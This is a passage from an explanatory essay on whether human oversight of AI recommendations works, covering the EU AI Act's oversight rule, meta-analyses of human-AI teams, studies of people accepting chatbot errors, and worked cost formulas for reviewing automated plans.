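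If that is true, the rule protects nobody, but it still makes the software easier to defend. An agency can answer complaints about errors or bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. When a decision turns out badly, the agency and the software company can blame that person, who never had a realistic chance of correcting it. In this way, the law supports what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

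Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered a risk score at his sentencing although the company that made the software kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because judges could weigh other factors and disregard the score. It did so without evidence of how often judges could recognise a wrong score.

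Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

At the waterworks, the first step might be to simulate 20 wrong doses and count how many the operators caught. If they caught six, the company could not present the operators as an adequate safeguard. It would have to improve the AI, the alarms or the staffing, or do without the system.

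Practitioners have raised similar doubts about the AI Act. One complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

### The case for keeping such rules

Article 14 meets some of Green's objections. It puts the first duty on the company that designed the system, and that company breaks the law if nobody can oversee the system effectively. The company cannot excuse an inaccurate system by adding a stop button, because accuracy and risk management are separate requirements. An operator blamed for an accident can point to training or authority that her employer was legally required to give her but did not.

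Without a law requiring human oversight, people may have less control than they do now. A company could leave out the manual controls to save money, or forbid staff to use them because every override uses extra energy. An operator who wants to switch off the AI can cite such a law to a manager who wants it left on.

Green's argument is also strongest for the decisions he studied. A judge may wait years to learn whether a risk score was right, and never learns what a person kept in jail would have done if released. Waterworks operators can measure chlorine within minutes, so they regularly get evidence of when the AI is wrong. They may still miss faults, but they have a much better chance than judges of learning to catch them.

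Democratic approval suits a court system better than a private factory, which cannot hold a public vote on each controller. The demand for evidence is easier to apply to a factory. Inspectors could read "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring providers to test their systems with typical operators and planted faults, and to publish how many faults the operators caught. If inspectors only check that the manual mentions automation bias and that the stop button works, Green's criticism will also apply to the AI Act. Even the NRC's yearly tests were designed to assess operators, so a plant that gave them an AI adviser would also need to test how well they notice its mistakes.

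## Experiments on whether human review improves decisions

Green wants organisations to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. In experiments, people with an AI usually do better than people without one, but the combination tends to do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. A reviewer helps most when the AI is often wrong and the reviewer can tell when it is. In some tasks, people contribute more by doing a separate part of the work than by checking the AI's answers.

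### What one review is worth

Reviewing recommendations pays off if the errors that the reviewer corrects cost more than the good advice that he or she spoils, plus the time spent. The average value of reviewing one recommendation is:

V = e × d × H − (1 − e) × f × G − c

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and H is the harm avoided by catching one. The reviewer also overrides a share f of the correct recommendations. Each of these overrides costs G, and every review costs c.

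In an invented example, a farm manager reviews watering plans. She catches 40 percent of the bad ones, saving $1,000 each time, and overrides 4 percent of the good ones, costing $300 each time. Each review takes $2 worth of her time. If 5 percent of the plans are bad, a review gains an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = $20 from catching bad plans and loses 0.95 × 0.04 × 300 = $11.40 from overriding good ones. After subtracting her time, the net value of a review, V, is $6.60.

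Suppose the supplier then improves the software so that only 2 percent of the plans are bad. The gain falls to $8, the loss rises to $11.76, and V is about −$5.80. Even without the reviewer's wages, the review would lose $3.76. V is zero when e = (f × G + c) / (d × H + f × G), which is 14 / 412, or about 3.4 percent. Below that error rate, the farm would save money by following every plan.

In practice, d and f may change with e. A manager who used to find a bad plan every week may look less carefully once bad plans turn up only every few months.

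The averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would flood a neighbour's house and cause $1 million of damage. If the manager caught 40 percent of these plans too, the value of each review would rise by $40, easily enough to justify reviewing. If she caught only 5 percent, because she had never seen such a plan, it would rise by $5 and V would still be slightly negative. Nobody can measure how well she catches an event that has not happened yet, so a fixed limit on the amount of water may be the better protection.

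The formula leaves out consent and accountability. A household may want to refuse a warmer living room even if refusing saves no money, and an adviser who must sign a recommendation has good reason to read it first. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a person should take part when the AI is more accurate. Ethical and legal reasons can be enough to keep a reviewer who makes the average result slightly worse, but then the organisation should not claim to keep her for accuracy.

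### What the combined experiments found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

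The researchers compared results using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by about 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Judged only on the measured results, it would have been better on average to leave the task to one of them, provided that somebody knew in advance which one to choose.

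People and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task (g = −0.54), but did better than either alone when people were better (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

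The effect also varied by task, with g at −0.27 for decisions, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The creative gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from such tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A writer can keep the AI's good paragraphs and replace the rest, whereas someone who can only accept or refuse a watering plan cannot keep just part of it.

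These averages cover very different experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore had AI agents search for newer experiments with generative AI and extract their data. By October 26, the agents had included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and the gap shrinks to −0.20 when eight unusual ones are left out.

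The agents may have made mistakes that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excludes work that has not been peer reviewed, so it is slow to include results with the newest models. Still, it reaches the same conclusion as the first analysis, using an almost entirely different set of studies.

Both analyses may underestimate what people can do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback on their answers. Participants were told the correct answers in only 10 of the 74. The formaldehyde-plant experiment was similarly brief, with three faults after less than an hour of training.

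When participants got both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcome, the human and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so some other difference between the studies may explain these results. If feedback is the cause, waterworks operators who can measure chlorine within minutes should be better reviewers than most participants in these experiments.

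### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people accept an AI's mistakes. They gave 1,372 participants puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. A well-known puzzle of this kind asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 parts if 5 machines make 5 parts in 5 minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes.

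Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o and did so on about half the puzzles. They did not know that the researchers had instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. People with access also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it.

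In the third experiment, the researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot rejected its answer. The last column uses these rates as d and f, with the farm manager's values for H, G and c.

| Experiment | Rejected a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer | Review pays if the error rate is above |
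|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 17% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 6% |

The last column is generous to the reviewers, because some people who rejected a wrong answer then gave another wrong one.

Payment and feedback together doubled the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected, without making them reject more of the right ones. The experiment cannot show which helped. Even with both, people solved only 46 percent of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64 percent on a puzzle they did without a chatbot.

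Time pressure made participants less likely to solve the puzzles that the chatbot was set to get wrong. In the second experiment, those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 20 percent of these puzzles, but only 12 percent when they had 30 seconds for each.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. This may sometimes be sensible, since a person who has no idea how to solve a puzzle loses little by trusting a chatbot that is usually good at puzzles. The AI's wrong answers were also ones that people tend to give on their own, which made them especially hard to catch. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises a similar problem in research, where people and AI may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature and data.

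Reviewers who are unsure can ask a colleague, but they must first admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit this, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

### Engineers first, algorithm last

People and software can also divide a task so that neither checks the other. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulated step of chip-making. A player had to find a recipe (settings for pressure, power, gas flow and temperature) that would make plasma etch a deep, narrow hole of exactly the right shape. Testing cost $1,000 per recipe, plus $1,000 per batch.

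The best of six engineers had more than seven years' experience and reached the target for $105,000. Three algorithms, which choose experiments in much the same way as Polybot's software, started with no knowledge of the process and made 100 attempts each. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the engineer's. The researchers let one attempt continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

The prices put the algorithms at a disadvantage because they tested one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while an engineer who tested four in a batch paid $1,250 per recipe. But this difference is far too small to explain why the algorithms' total cost was seven times as high.

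The researchers then gave the algorithms the engineer's results up to one of five points in the search, along with a narrower range of settings that the engineer considered promising. The engineer had no further input after that. With the earliest handover, fewer than half of the attempts beat the engineer working alone. When the handover came at the third point, the best algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, about half the engineer's. Later handovers cost more because the engineer spent money on fine adjustments that the algorithm made more efficiently.

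Much of the engineer's knowledge went into narrowing the range. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the target in the full range and a 0.27 percent chance in the engineer's range, 90 times higher. The engineer therefore kept control of the operating limits and the starting point but gave up the individual choices.

A real team would have to pick the handover point without trying all five. The $105,000 figure also comes from a single attempt by one engineer in a simulator. Kanarik and colleagues expect that algorithms with built-in knowledge of the process could take over earlier, so the best division of labour may have changed since 2023.

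They also warn that engineers would have to resist stepping in. In 95 percent of their recipes, the engineers changed only one or two settings at a time. The algorithms changed many at once and sometimes tried recipes that looked like a step backwards, so an engineer who cancelled every strange recipe would often override a good one.

In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

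### Managers who change automatic orders

Shop managers who override software risk their employer's money, whereas participants in a laboratory experiment lose little if they are wrong. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports a trial at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because past sales are a poor guide to a new product's future sales.

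A later trial had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied merchants at a car-parts chain who could change the sales forecast used by an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by 4.92 percent compared with leaving everything to the software. The trial covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix.

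Changing a forecast may suit people better than changing an order. Suppose a merchant hears that a local taxi firm is selling its old diesel cars. She knows that fewer people will need brake pads for those cars, so she lowers the forecast from 40 sets to 10. The algorithm still works out how many to stock, given the cost of storage and the risk of running out. If she changed the order instead, she would have to do that calculation in her head. Neither of the two trials compared the two kinds of change directly, so they do not prove that this explains the difference.

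In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments to forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the change was large. A company could therefore ask for a second opinion on increases, although this would delay its response when demand does jump.

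An override that looks like a mistake may also serve a purpose that the software does not account for. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) found that managers of five supermarkets consistently changed the orders that the software advised. The software was designed to minimise costs, and managers may have had other incentives. For example, a manager with too few staff to unpack a delivery on Saturday has a good reason to move it to Thursday. Before a company counts such a change as a mistake, it should check whether the software's goal includes the cost of unpacking.

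*Against Your Better Judgment?*, which includes a survey of 149 forecasters, recommends that companies limit forecast adjustments, require written reasons for them and check their results. Requiring written reasons could discourage careless overrides, but a busy manager might also approve a bad order to avoid the paperwork.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who first writes down her own answer cannot simply copy the AI's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. Some of the AI systems were real and others simulated. The table's shares of errors caught and of correct advice overridden are calculated from the counts in the paper.

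| Diagnosis | Clinicians' first answer correct | AI correct | Final answer correct | AI errors caught (d) | Correct AI advice overridden (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heartbeat patterns | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
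| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

In three of the seven studies, the final answers were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's. In all three, the clinicians were initially at least as accurate as the AI. In the knee study, the radiologists corrected two-thirds of the AI's mistakes (203) but also rejected 249 of its correct answers. If all mistakes are equally serious and the time spent on review is ignored, review improves on the AI only when reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this condition.

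These studies cannot show whether judging first helped, because no comparison group saw the AI's answer straight away. They do suggest a drawback, since people may cling to their first answer. When radiologists were wrong about a knee and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 84 percent of the time. In the study of bowel lesions, the figure was only 23 percent.

Judging first also takes longer. If 5 percent of the plans are bad and judging first raised the farm manager's cost per review from $2 to $10, she would have to catch 56 percent of the bad plans instead of 40 percent for her reviews to be as useful as before.

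### Showing uncertainty

An AI can display how confident it is so that the reviewer knows which recommendations to check more carefully. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence figures nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the analysis does not show that the explanations caused those gains.

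A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. Suppose an AI is 95 percent confident in a group of watering plans, and the manager skips reviewing them to save time. If 20 percent of the plans are bad, she gives up about $68 per plan, using the same values as before. Telling reviewers how earlier recommendations turned out would let them discover that the confidence figure is wrong, and Berger and colleagues' findings suggest that explanations are also more useful with such feedback.

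Campagner and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can make people defer to the AI more. They recommend explanations that show how reliable a particular answer is or offer alternatives to consider, which takes the reviewer more time than reading a single answer.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

If the software can flag its doubtful recommendations, a company can review only those. Suppose 20 of 1,000 watering plans are bad, and the software flags 100 plans, including 12 of the bad ones. Reviewing all 1,000 would lose the company about $5,800. Reviewing only the flagged plans would gain it about $3,500, because 12 percent of them are bad, compared with 2 percent of all plans.

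The other eight bad plans take effect without review, though a full review would have caught about three of them. The calculation also assumes that the software is unsure when it is wrong, which was not guaranteed at A-Lab. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged plans would test that assumption, but it would add some work and lead to a few mistaken overrides.

The 2020 car-parts trial suggests that the retailer could also choose cases for human review by letting merchants override the tool only for products with growing sales. The retailer would need a new trial to confirm that this works, because the researchers found the pattern by dividing their results into subgroups.

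### Planting known errors

A company can also mix deliberately wrong recommendations into the real ones and see whether reviewers notice. None of the studies described here tested this as a remedy. The closest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave, whose participants solved puzzles with a chatbot and rejected more of its wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and told immediately whether they were right. But about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and a workplace could hardly add that many wrong recommendations.

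By planting errors, organisations could at least measure d, the share of errors a reviewer catches, which most of them do not know. They would need to plant a fair number, because a reviewer who catches 8 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate from about 19 to 64 percent.

Planted errors could also make reviewers too suspicious, especially people who already undervalue AI advice, as many of the German farmers in the Bonn experiment did. If the farm manager started to override 6 percent of the good plans instead of 4, that would cost an extra $5.88 per plan at a real error rate of 2 percent. To make up for it, she would have to catch 69 percent of the bad plans instead of 40 percent. The company must also make sure that a planted error never reaches the field if she misses it.

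### Fewer prompts

Habitual approval means accepting a proposal without examining it, because the previous ones were fine. It is a risk wherever requests are frequent, and Google's operators would have faced it if they had kept approving each change to the cooling.

Asking for review less often could help if people then read more carefully, but these studies did not test that either. In a hypothetical case, an operator hurries through 100 proposals a day, five of them wrong, and catches one error in ten, or one every two days. If she saw only the ten riskiest, three of them wrong, and caught half of those errors, she would catch three every two days.

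The assumed improvement in her attention is a guess. A company could test it by randomly assigning operators to many or few prompts and comparing how many errors they catch. The two wrong proposals among the other 90 would go through unchecked every day, so the company should skip review only for proposals whose worst result it can tolerate or reverse.
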